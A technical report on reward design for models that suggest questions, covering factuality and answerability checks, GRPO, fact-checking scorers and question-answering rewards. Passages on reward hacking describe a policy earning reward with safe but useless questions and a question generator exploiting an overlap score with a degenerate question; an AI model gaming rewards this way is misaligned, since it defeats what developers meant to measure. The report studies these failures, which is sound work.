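# Factuality and answerability rewards for training models that suggest questions

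## Suggested questions, and how they come to be false or unanswerable

Query suggestion is the task of writing questions or requests that a user can send to a system with a click. Search engines, chat assistants and shopping apps all offer these suggestions, which save typing and help people who have only a vague idea of what they want or what the system can do. Language models now write many of them, and some assume something false or ask for something the system cannot deliver. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. This method can be used to train out both faults if someone can write a score that measures them.

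Alibaba's shopping assistant is a typical case. When a user types a message, the app shows three follow-ups as clickable buttons. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to the model that writes them. Each follow-up must be under 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and sound like the user, not the assistant. The follow-ups should narrow a broad request and suggest alternatives or complements to a specific one. For the request "buy something", the instructions give "Can you show me popular items right now?" as a good follow-up. When the user clicks a follow-up, a downstream system (the assistant, search engine or agent that has to respond) receives it like any typed message.

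The same paper gives the criteria a second language model uses to grade the suggestions, with examples of bad ones, two of which recur throughout this report. It lists "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP?" under factual accuracy, since one Philippine peso is worth about two US cents. "Can you tell me if it will rain tomorrow?" is under answerability, since a shopping assistant doesn't handle weather. ByteDance, which makes the assistant Cici, also separates the two faults. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the company's checklist for human annotators, which has one entry for information that is objectively wrong or made up and another for requests beyond the assistant's abilities, such as asking it for a video.

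Older work on suggesting questions focused on usefulness. In *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions*, Rosset, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied the "People Also Ask" box in Microsoft's search engine Bing, where somebody searching for the price of a Nissan GT-R might see a question about leasing one. They listed five ways for a suggestion to be useless. It could miss the user's intent, be too specific, ask what the user must already know, repeat the query, or repeat the answer on the page. The list does not include being false or unanswerable. Their main system ranked candidate questions that another system had retrieved. Questions that people have asked before at least come with a record of what happened when they asked them, but retrieval can only offer questions already in the pool. A language model can write a new question to fit the conversation, but it can also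 write one about a product that does not exist or a service that nobody built.

### What a question takes for granted

When a question contains a factual error, the error is usually in its presupposition, which is what the question takes for granted. It is not obvious that the question itself can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the standard view is that asking is a kind of requesting, and a request for information asserts nothing. In 1976, the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel gave a strict definition of presupposition, under which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. For example, "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Logicians call a reply that denies the presupposition a corrective answer, because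 it rejects the question instead of answering it.

Ordinary words can introduce presuppositions that are easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many sources, including definite descriptions ("the sale"), names, verbs like "know" and "stop", and clauses with "before" or "after". Unlike the rest of a sentence's meaning, presuppositions tend to survive when the sentence becomes a question. "The knave stole the tarts" implies that there is a knave and that the knave did something illegal. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still implies that there is a knave, but not that the knave did anything illegal.

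Under the strict definition, the peso example is a borderline case. "Which colours does the 1-peso iPhone 15 come in?" has a false presupposition, because no list of colours could be a true answer. "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP?" has a true answer, namely no, but it can still mislead. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued for studying what people presuppose when they speak, more than what sentences presuppose. People do not normally ask a shopkeeper about offers they know to be absurd, so when the shop itself puts the question on a button, the reader may fairly assume that such an offer is at least possible. Alibaba's criterion covers questions like this too, since it rules out any "clearly fictional or impossible statements". Its other bad examples (a flying electric scooter, earbuds that never need charging) are mostly yes-or-no questions of the same sort, so a checker that looked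 only for false presuppositions in the strict sense would miss most of them.

A false suggestion can do harm before anyone clicks it. People often adjust their beliefs to fit what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call accommodation, and a shopper has good reason to assume that a shop knows its own stock. How often suggestions have this effect is an open question. There is better evidence about what happens after the click, though the experiments used questions written as if by users, not suggestions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries of five strengths, from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason step by step before answering still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims on average,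 and 37 to 70% at the most insistent level. The models date from December 2025 or earlier, and a short shopping question is closer to the mild end of the scale, so the higher figures probably overstate the danger here. Small models can do much worse. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), one that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, at least 42 percentage points more than any comparable model.

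An assistant can correct false premises when it answers, but methods for doing this can mishandle questions whose premises are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13%. The methods that caught most such questions tended to do worst on the other 87%, because their fact-checking step rejected true presuppositions along with false ones. Developers can't avoid this trade-off with questions that users type, but a system that suggests questions can avoid writing ones with false premises.

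Unsupported text from a language model, known as hallucination, may contradict a source the model was given, or it may be wrong about the world. Suppose the product page in the conversation gives a phone's battery as 4,000 mAh and the suggestion reads "Does the 5,000 mAh battery last two days?" The suggestion contradicts the source, and a checker can find the error by comparing the two texts. The 1-peso iPhone contradicts nothing in the conversation, so a checker has to know roughly what phones cost, or look it up, to find the error. A suggestion can also agree with its source and still be wrong about the world, as when it repeats last month's price from an outdated product page. Researchers often call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, and Alibaba's criterion concerns factuality.

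### What the downstream system can answer

Whether a question is answerable depends on something outside the question. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer business questions by calling tools, such as a database search or a program that runs Python code, and writing a reply from the results. The paper sorts questions into three categories.

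A question is classed as "no workflow" if the agent cannot turn it into steps it can carry out, because the subject is out of scope or a tool is missing. The paper's example is a question about orders put to an agent without access to order data. A question is classed as "no knowledge" if the agent understands it and runs the right tools, but the data contain nothing for the specific values in the question. In the paper's example, a user mistypes the year as 2042, so the last tool call returns nothing. Any question that gets a meaningful reply is answerable, such as one asking how many invoices were paid late in a period the database covers.

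Their counts show how much answerability depends on the system. They gave the same 2,029 logged questions to two invoice agents, one with a tool for running Python and one without. A language model then read each complete run and assigned a category. It marked 391 questions as answerable for the agent without Python and 488 for the agent with it. For a third agent, which dealt with orders, missing data was the main obstacle, with 1,322 questions categorized as "no knowledge" and 384 as "no workflow". These figures are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, since users had originally put many of the questions to differently configured agents. The authors also concede that the first two categories are not clearly separate, because an agent may choose its next step based on what the last tool returned.

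A question can be free of factual errors and still be a bad suggestion because the app can't answer it. "Will it rain tomorrow?" assumes nothing false, but a shopping app has no workflow for answering it. The app could answer the same question if it were connected to a weather service.

Conversely, the peso question has an absurd premise but can still count as answerable. It does if the assistant replies that the iPhone 15 costs far more than 1 peso and names a price, since that is a meaningful response. If the assistant instead searches the catalogue for iPhones at 1 peso and passes on an empty result, the question falls under "no knowledge". The question's wording doesn't determine which will happen. An answerability score therefore cannot replace a factuality score, because false suggestions could score as answerable if the assistant is good at correcting people.

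Answerability can be measured in two ways, and later results depend on which is used. Judged answerability is a model's estimate from reading the question without running it, and Alibaba's criteria yield this kind of estimate. Executed answerability comes from sending the question to the downstream system and inspecting the result. Spaeh and colleagues argue that judging answerability beforehand is hard, because a language model sees little of the tools and data in advance, and that assessing it after execution is much easier, because the whole run is there to read. However, executed answerability requires running the system for every question.

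An unanswerable suggestion wastes a click and misinforms the user about what the system is for, as the rain button in a shopping app does. *Never the Number* (2026) describes an assistant that uses suggestions to show users its limits. When its clarifying questions fail, or the user gives a thumbs-down, it drops the current line and proposes the nearest questions it can answer.

### Why clicks reveal neither fault

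The usual measure of a suggestion is its click-through rate, the share of displays that end in a click. Companies already have this data, and it comes from real users. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which describes a large production assistant, still uses click-through rate as its core metric, alongside human comparisons and checklists that language models fill in.

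But users click a suggestion before they see the response, so a bad response cannot have influenced the click. Search researchers have long separated the relevance users perceive before clicking from their satisfaction afterwards, and *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) notes that the two correlate. That correlation is enough for many purposes, but it fails in the cases at issue here, where a suggestion looks good but leads to a poor response, as with a phone for one peso. *QueryAgent-R1* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from Alibaba's commerce group, describes this pattern in search, where some suggested queries draw many clicks but few purchases because the products behind them disappoint. The 2020 Bing study had already warned that relying on user feedback alone could favour "click-bait" suggestions.

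Clicks give some information about falsehood, because a user can spot a blatant absurdity and ignore it. But users ignore nearly all suggestions. In an online trial of *InitGen* (2026), a system that generates openings for conversations with an assistant, the click-through rate rose from 0.95% to 1.61%. Even after that improvement, more than 98% of displays ended without a click, and nobody recorded why. Clicks also depend on position. Yin and colleagues found that users tend to click whichever suggestion comes first, and in building their training data they kept only the cases where a user had passed over an earlier suggestion to click a later one. Clicks are also slow to accumulate. One click-based system that the *Quality Over Clicks* paper cites needed more than 20 million interaction records, which a newly launched assistant does not have.

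What users do after the click (asking again, giving up, buying) reveals more about the response than the click does, but this evidence arrives later and reflects the quality of everything downstream as well as that of the suggestion. Someone has to check the suggested questions to catch false or unanswerable ones directly.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given an input, here the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible output. During training, outputs are sampled from the policy. Each sample, called a rollout, receives a numerical reward, and an update shifts the policy's probabilities towards outputs with higher rewards. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate good examples through supervised fine-tuning, so that the early rollouts are at least sensible.

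The reward can come from a reward model, trained on preference data to predict what people will choose. ByteDance trained such models on 950,000 pairs of suggestions, each containing one that a user clicked and one that the same user ignored. A reward model of this kind misses whatever clicks don't reveal. The alternative is a judge model, a language model that scores each output against written criteria. If the criteria mention impossible prices, a judge model can mark down a suggestion about a 1-peso iPhone without any click data.

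Many of the systems in this field turn rewards into updates by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of work on mathematical reasoning at the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024. For each input the policy produces a group of rollouts, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a user writes "I want a new phone", and the policy produces four suggestions. A judge model scores each suggestion 1 if it passes every criterion and 0 otherwise.

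| Suggestion | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Android phones have a battery above 5,000 mAh? | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP? | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Can you tell me if it will rain tomorrow? | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Which phones under 10,000 PHP support fast charging? | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and last suggestions more likely in this kind of conversation and the middle two less likely. The false suggestion and the unanswerable one both get −1, which doesn't indicate which criterion each one failed, so the policy has to learn the difference over many groups.

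If all four suggestions get the same reward, whether they are all good or all bad, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A group with one success gives a stronger training signal. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the good suggestion gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. If a judge model's scores vary by 0.1 through noise, GRPO can give that noise as much weight as the difference between a sound question and a false one.

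Most set-ups also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, commonly the model that training started from. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The objective is then the average reward minus this penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two suggestions a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. ByteDance used a coefficient of 0.1 (and measured drift from the policy just before each update), which would make the penalty 0.037. Alibaba's coefficient of 0.001 would make it less than 0.0004, which is negligible when rewards run from 0 to 1.

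The brake is there because a reward only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking happens when the policy finds outputs that raise the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. If the only rewards are for factuality and answerability, the policy can easily do this by suggesting safe questions. For example, when a user writes "I want to buy a router", the policy suggests "Can you recommend a router?" That question presupposes nothing false and any shopping assistant can respond to it, but it doesn't help the user. Alibaba's criteria list it as a bad example under a third heading, information gain, which covers whether a suggestion adds to or narrows the original request.

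## Checking whether generated text is true

A factuality reward needs an automatic check, because each training step involves hundreds of texts. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the Chinese company Baidu to write more accurate answers. Each step covered 64 questions with eight rollouts each, so the check had to score 512 answers before each policy update. Researchers developed most of these checks for long answers, so the results below concern answers except where the text mentions suggestions. The checks differ mainly in where they get their evidence.

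### Searching for every claim

Long texts usually mix true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole text is too crude. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into atomic facts, which are short statements carrying one piece of information each. They then counted how many of these facts a chosen source supports:

factual precision = supported facts / all facts in the text

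At first, freelancers did the counting by comparing biographies written by three commercial models with Wikipedia, at $4 per biography. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%. At that price, checking the 512 texts in one training step would cost about $2,000. Min and colleagues therefore automated the work. One language model splits the text into facts, a search tool fetches Wikipedia passages for each fact, and another model decides whether the passages support it.

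The automated scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but only with the best variant of the checker for each model. One variant was off by 0.4 points on ChatGPT's biographies and by 9.9 on those from the search engine Perplexity. The scores are also averages over many texts, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the better checker of single facts but often gave the worse average, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so they didn't cancel out. Accurate averages are enough for ranking models, but GRPO compares individual rollouts, so individual scores must be accurate when the checker is used as a reward.

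The formula also assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never conflicts with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. The assumption that every fact matters equally is doubtful in a shop, where a wrong price does more harm than a wrong name for a colour.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or state and keep the details needed to identify it. FActScore's extractor takes everything, including opinions and figures of speech that no source could support. VeriScore's extraction model reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace a pronoun such as "it" with "the iPhone 15". VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query, and a model marks the claim as supported or unsupported based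 on up to ten results.

Suppose an assistant describes the iPhone 15 like this: "It came out in September 2023. It has a 6.1-inch screen, a USB-C port and a 5,000 mAh battery. It is a lovely phone." The extractor ignores the last sentence, which is an opinion, and finds four claims. The search results support the date, the screen and the port, but not the battery capacity, which is about 3,350 mAh. Factual precision is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. If the extractor had kept the opinion and the checker had found no support for it, precision would have been 3/5, or 0.6.

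An answer consisting only of the first sentence would have a precision of 1. To stop short answers from winning this way, VeriScore also measures recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims that models make in answers to that type of question. The final score combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 6, the longer answer has a recall of 3/6 and an F1 of 0.6. The one-sentence answer has a recall of 1/6 and an F1 of about 0.29. This correction doesn't work well for suggestions, because a button with fewer than 30 tokens has room for one or two claims, and assuming more doesn't make a question better.

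VeriScore is expensive to run with commercial models. Checking 400 answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. Song and colleagues also trained open models for the job, which removes the fee, but extracting the claims from 400 answers still took about four hours on one graphics processor. Later versions, such as *VeriFastScore* (2025), are faster. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, which was built for use during training and takes under five seconds per answer instead of two minutes. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

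A more basic problem is that "unsupported" rarely means "false". Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, so about 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample had no clear evidence against them. A reward based on these verdicts mostly penalizes claims that are hard to look up. All three annotators gave the same label to 82% of the 50 claims they shared. The best open verifier reached an F1 of 0.841 against the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

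Failing to find a product in a shop's catalogue is good evidence that the shop doesn't sell it, because the catalogue is meant to list everything the shop sells. Failing to find something in a web search is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Comparing the text with a tool's output

A recommender agent has usually just called a tool, and what it tells the user about a restaurant or product should match what the tool returned. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check built on this basis for Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services. A model receives the tool outputs, the agent's response, a list of item identifiers, the user's location and the time, and lists the errors it finds without searching the web. If an item's identifier is missing from the tool output, the agent has invented the item. Otherwise the model compares the name,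 address, distance, rating, price and a few other details, ignoring errors too small to affect the user's decision. It also looks for obvious mistakes in any general advice, relying only on its own knowledge.

To make training data, annotators first labelled 2,000 responses by hand. The team wrote instructions based on the patterns they found, and a language model followed these to label real responses, producing a set of 9,391. About 65% of the responses were clean, 33% had an error about an item and 12% had an error in the general content, with some having both. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 70.71% accuracy after training on this data. The best model not trained on it, Meituan's own LongCat-Flash-Chat, reached 67.34%, and GPT-4.1 reached 62.96%.

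An accuracy of 70.71% is low for a checker that will steer training. If the test data has the same mix as the full set, and each response counts once, a checker that passed every response would be right about 65% of the time. The F1 score of 82.84% is higher but adds no information, because for every model in the comparison it equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy. This happens when the count includes no true negatives. It is also unclear how often people would agree with the labels, because Zeng and colleagues compared machine and human judgments for their data on following instructions and on relevance, but not for the factual data.

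Zeng and colleagues found that about 73% of the mistakes existing models made on this task were false alarms. Their reward falls to zero if the factual check detects even one error, so a false alarm removes all credit for a sound response. They trained a large recommender with this check and several other rewards, and its score for predicted user behaviour rose by 19%. That score doesn't measure whether the recommender made fewer false statements.

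For suggestions, this check works best when the question is about something already on the screen, such as the battery size on an open product page. But good suggestions often go beyond what the tools have fetched. A shopper looking at a phone might see a question about waterproof cases before any tool has searched for them. A checker that treated every detail missing from the tool output as an error would reject many suggestions that introduce new topics.

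### Searching before training starts

Li and colleagues kept the search but moved it out of the training loop. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the model as it was before this training and extracted the claims. A larger model compared each claim with ten passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and labelled it supported, refuted or undecided. The researchers removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and used the rest as a checklist for that question, with about 11 entries on average for the 14-billion-parameter model. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness model, which scores a claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

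During reinforcement learning, a small model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every entry as consistent, contradictory or missing. Three scores follow:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

truthfulness = average score of all claims in the answer

If a checklist has ten facts and an answer states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three, recall is 0.6 and checklist precision is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the truthfulness model gives the answer's claims an average of 0.8, the factual part of the reward is 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.40, or about 0.76, using the weights that Li and colleagues preferred (1/4 for recall, 1/4 for precision and 1/2 for truthfulness). The reward also has terms for general quality, length and format. It includes the truthfulness score because the checklist contains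 only facts the base model produced beforehand, so a new falsehood on another subject would affect neither recall nor checklist precision.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B under different weights. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Preferred on LongFact |
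|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most accurate answers, but those answers covered much less, and GPT-4.1 usually preferred the base model's answers. Using the checklist alone improved accuracy only slightly. Using both improved accuracy without reducing coverage.

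Some of the improvement in FActScore may come from the policy learning what one checker accepts. Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the claims used for the reward and judged the final FActScore results, using the same copy of Wikipedia each time. The preference judgments come from a different model, GPT-4.1, but they reflect how comprehensive an answer is as well as how accurate it is.

The truthfulness model matched its labels on 83.47% of 3,000 test claims. Those labels also came from Qwen2.5-72B, so the figure measures agreement with another model, not with people. Half the test claims were false, which makes the task look easier than it is in use. Among the claims that the base model produced and that could be settled using Wikipedia, fewer than 5% were false. If the truthfulness model errs equally often on true and false claims, then out of 1,000 such claims it would catch 38 of the roughly 46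 false ones and wrongly mark down 158 of the 954 true ones. About four in five of the claims it marked down would therefore be true. Averaging over an answer with dozens of claims reduces some of this noise, but it would help little with a suggestion that has only one or two.

With this method, computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds with FActScore. Preparing the checklists took about 20 hours, but training saves more than that within 100 steps. The checklists can be reused because most facts in Wikipedia stay true for years. Prices and stock can change within a day, so a shop using month-old checklists would reward its model for quoting outdated prices.

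### Asking a model that has no evidence

The check that takes the least compute is to ask a language model whether a text is true without giving it anything to consult. Alibaba's judge for suggestions works this way and responds in 1.15 seconds on average. Such a judge can reliably reject a suggestion about a flying electric scooter, because that takes only general knowledge. It is much less useful for catching a wrong specification. For example, a suggestion might ask how long a scooter's 360 watt-hour battery takes to charge when the battery actually holds 280 watt-hours. Both figures are ordinary for a scooter, so the wording doesn't show which is right.

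Min and colleagues measured how much retrieval matters when a model checks the facts in biographies. Human checkers found support for 42.5% of the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% when it judged from memory and 47.6% when it could read retrieved passages. Current models can recall far more than these models from 2023, but training cannot supply facts that change after it ends, such as a price that a seller changed this morning.

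In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun and colleagues compared a judge model's verdicts on 500 suggestions with human annotations and found 90.40% agreement, the best available figure for suggestions themselves. This is encouraging, but the figure covers answerability and information gain as well as factuality, and the paper doesn't report them separately. It also appears to describe Qwen3-Max, which graded the finished system, rather than the smaller model that supplied the rewards during training. If the annotators judged from the wording alone, they would have missed the same wrong specifications as the judge, and the agreement rate would overstate the judge's accuracy.

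Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), another Alibaba group, tested in *E-GenRM* how much a judge improves when it can look things up. They trained the judge to choose the better of two responses from a shopping assistant, and compared its choices with those of e-commerce experts in 373 cases. The judge agreed with the experts 83.38% of the time when it had only the conversation and any product information supplied with it, and 87.40% of the time (about 15 more cases) when it could also make one search of a product encyclopedia or customer reviews. This is only indirect evidence about factual accuracy, because the experts were choosing the better response overall. They had also seen what the shopper did next, which the judge had not.

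The judge searched in only 22% of its judgments. During training it received a bonus for searching when the conversation lacked a decisive fact, provided it then chose correctly, and a penalty for searching needlessly or failing to search when it needed to. A version without this training searched 96% of the time and did slightly worse, at 86.33%. Giving the trained judge the results of two searches in every case brought no improvement either (87.13%). A factuality reward could therefore keep most of the benefit of searching with far fewer searches. Sun, Zhao and colleagues list detailed compatibility, current stock and recent customer feedback as facts that need a search. An encyclopedia and a set of reviews can help with compatibility and feedback, but checking current stock requires the shop's own records.

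### Applying the checks to a question

Consider the suggestion "Which Xiaomi routers under 2,500 PHP support Wi-Fi 6?" Alibaba's criteria include a similar question as a good example, but it begins "Do you have any", which leaves open whether such a router exists. "Which" takes it for granted that one does. The whole presupposition is that there is at least one Xiaomi router that costs less than 2,500 pesos and supports Wi-Fi 6, a wireless standard. Several simpler statements have to be true as well:

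| What the question takes for granted | Where a checker can find out |
|---|---|
| Xiaomi makes routers | A judge model's own knowledge |
| Routers can support Wi-Fi 6 | A judge model's own knowledge |
| Some Xiaomi routers support Wi-Fi 6 | Product specifications, though a recent model probably knows |
| At least one of those costs under 2,500 PHP | The live catalogue |
| The user can buy it in this shop now | The live catalogue, with current stock |

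The last row is not part of the question's literal meaning, but comes from its being on a button in a shop's app.

Splitting the question into parts can hide the error. Suppose the shop stocks two Xiaomi routers, one at 1,300 PHP without Wi-Fi 6 and one at 3,500 PHP with it. The claims "the shop sells a Xiaomi router under 2,500 PHP" and "the shop sells a Xiaomi router with Wi-Fi 6" are both true, so a checker that tested them separately would report a factual precision of 1, even though no router fits the question. Song and colleagues found the same problem in long answers, where confirming the parts of a claim did not confirm the connection between them. To check a suggestion, the checker has to look for a single product that matches the brand, the price and the feature.

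The checks above also need an extra step before they can work on questions. Claim extractors look for statements, and a question may not contain any, so something has to rewrite the question as the statements it presupposes. A mistake in that rewrite carries through to the score. Some good suggestions, such as "Can you show me popular items right now?", will still yield nothing to check, and a developer has to choose how to score them. VeriScore's formula gives 0 to a text with no supported claims, and the truthfulness score of Li and colleagues is 0 when there are no claims. A variant they tested, which scores only the claims that the checklist doesn't cover, gives 1 when none are left. A score of 0 would push the policy to put a factual assumption into every question, while a score of 1 would make vague questions the safest choice.

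For yes-or-no questions, the checker instead has to decide whether a yes is plausible. It shouldn't require the answer to be yes, because "Does this headset support noise cancellation?" is a reasonable question even if the headset doesn't. A judge model with general knowledge can usually assess plausibility without searching, as with the 1-peso iPhone. Checking the "which" question requires searching the catalogue by brand, price and feature, because a plausible combination may still match nothing on sale. That search is most of the work of answering the question.

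## Scoring a question by how well a question-answering model answers it

The oldest automatic test of whether a question can be answered is to have a model try to answer it. A generator writes a question about a passage, a question-answering model reads the same passage and answers, and the answer's score becomes the generator's reward. Researchers developed this reward between about 2017 and 2022 to produce reading tests and training data, so the results below concern questions about passages, not suggestions. The method falls between judged and executed answerability because a model does try to answer the question, but that model reads only one passage and is not the assistant that will serve the user.

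Question generators at that time learned by imitation, often from SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), a set of about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. SQuAD has only one question for each answer, so imitation penalized every other sensible wording. With a reward, any question that leads to the answer can score well.

The answering models were extractive, meaning they answered by picking a span of words from the passage. Suppose the passage is "The iPhone 15 has a 6.1-inch screen and a battery of about 3,350 mAh", and the generator has to write a question whose answer is "3,350 mAh". If the answering model picks "about 3,350 mAh", two of its three words are right, so precision is 2/3, and none is missing, so recall is 1. The F1 score is 0.8, and an overlap reward gives the generator that score. Scialom and Staiano (2019), in *Ask to Learn*, trace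 this kind of reward to work by Yuan and colleagues in 2017. A confidence reward is instead the probability that the answering model assigns to the span it picks, whether or not that span is right.

### Higher scores, worse questions

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tested whether higher scores meant better questions. They took a generator trained on SQuAD and trained it further on the overlap score, on a fluency score from a language model, or on both. With both rewards, the overlap score rose by 2 points and the fluency score also improved. But when three workers rated questions from 1 to 5, the average rating fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance. The original human-written questions were rated 4.67 and 4.72.

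The generator that had only the overlap reward earned it with a question nobody would ask. One passage listed "john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)" among the founders of the United Methodist Church, and the two names were the target answer. The generator wrote "who in anglicans ?". Because "anglicans" comes straight after the names, that word was enough to point the answering model to them.

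Across all the rated questions, the overlap score correlated with human ratings of relevance at 0.439. Low scores were a good sign of bad questions, but high scores didn't separate mediocre questions from good ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested using the score to discard or rerank finished questions. This can filter out bad questions without training the generator to exploit the score's errors.

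### Why confidence is a weak proxy

An overlap reward needs a known answer, which nobody has for a newly written suggestion. A confidence reward doesn't need one, but it has a flaw because of how extractive models compute confidence. The model gives each candidate span a raw score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The next table uses invented scores for three spans from the iPhone passage, which doesn't mention a power bank.

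| Question | "3,350 mAh" | "6.1-inch" | "iPhone 15" | Confidence | Confidence if "no answer" is an option with a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the battery capacity? | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| How many mAh does the power bank hold? | 1 | −3 | −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Every span fits the power bank question much worse, so all three raw scores are 5 points lower. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, which are unchanged, so a model that must return a span is equally confident on both questions. Its confidence measures how far the best span outscores the others, not whether that span answers the question. Adding a "no answer" option solves the problem here, provided the model has learned to score that option sensibly.

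Real models behaved like this. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from SQuAD questions one at a time, keeping only cuts that left the model's answer unchanged. One passage gave the practice locations of two football teams. For "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model gave the start of the right answer a probability of 0.90. Removing "Broncos" made it impossible to tell which team the question meant, but the probability rose to 0.92. They cut another question, about what the inventor Nikola Tesla did with an investor's money, to the single word "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

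These models were trained only on questions with answers. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that such training lets a model succeed by choosing the most related span, without checking that the text supports it. They added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, each with a tempting wrong answer in its passage. For example, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" goes with a passage that mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling but never names it. The tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the passage does name. The best system they tested reached an F1 of 85.8% on the original questions but only 66.3% on the mixed set, even after training with unanswerable questions. On the mixed set, people scored 89.5% and a program that always abstained scored 48.9%. Current language models are far better at reading comprehension, but a reward computed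 from a forced choice still has the flaw shown in the table.

### Subtracting what the reader already has

A suggestion should not ask for what is already on the screen, and a plain answerability score encourages exactly that, because a model finds such questions easiest. Scialom and Staiano worked on this problem. Their generator saw one source sentence from a paragraph and had to write a question that the sentence did not answer but the paragraph did. The reward was a difference between two confidences:

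reward = confidence when reading the paragraph − confidence when reading the source sentence

Suppose the source sentence says that a phone comes in five colours, and the paragraph then describes its battery. "How many colours are there?" might get a confidence of 0.9 on both texts, for a reward of 0. "What is the battery capacity?" might get 0.9 on the paragraph and 0.2 on the sentence, for a reward of 0.7. An unrelated question that gets 0.3 on both texts also earns 0. Subtracting the sentence score from the paragraph score removes the reward for repeating known information, and for any wording that makes the model confident regardless of the text.

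It does not remove false confidence that appears only when the model reads the longer text. If the source sentence contains no names, the question about the 1937 treaty could score low with the sentence and high with the paragraph, where the model can pick the Bald Eagle Protection Act as its answer. The question would then earn a large reward even though it is unanswerable.

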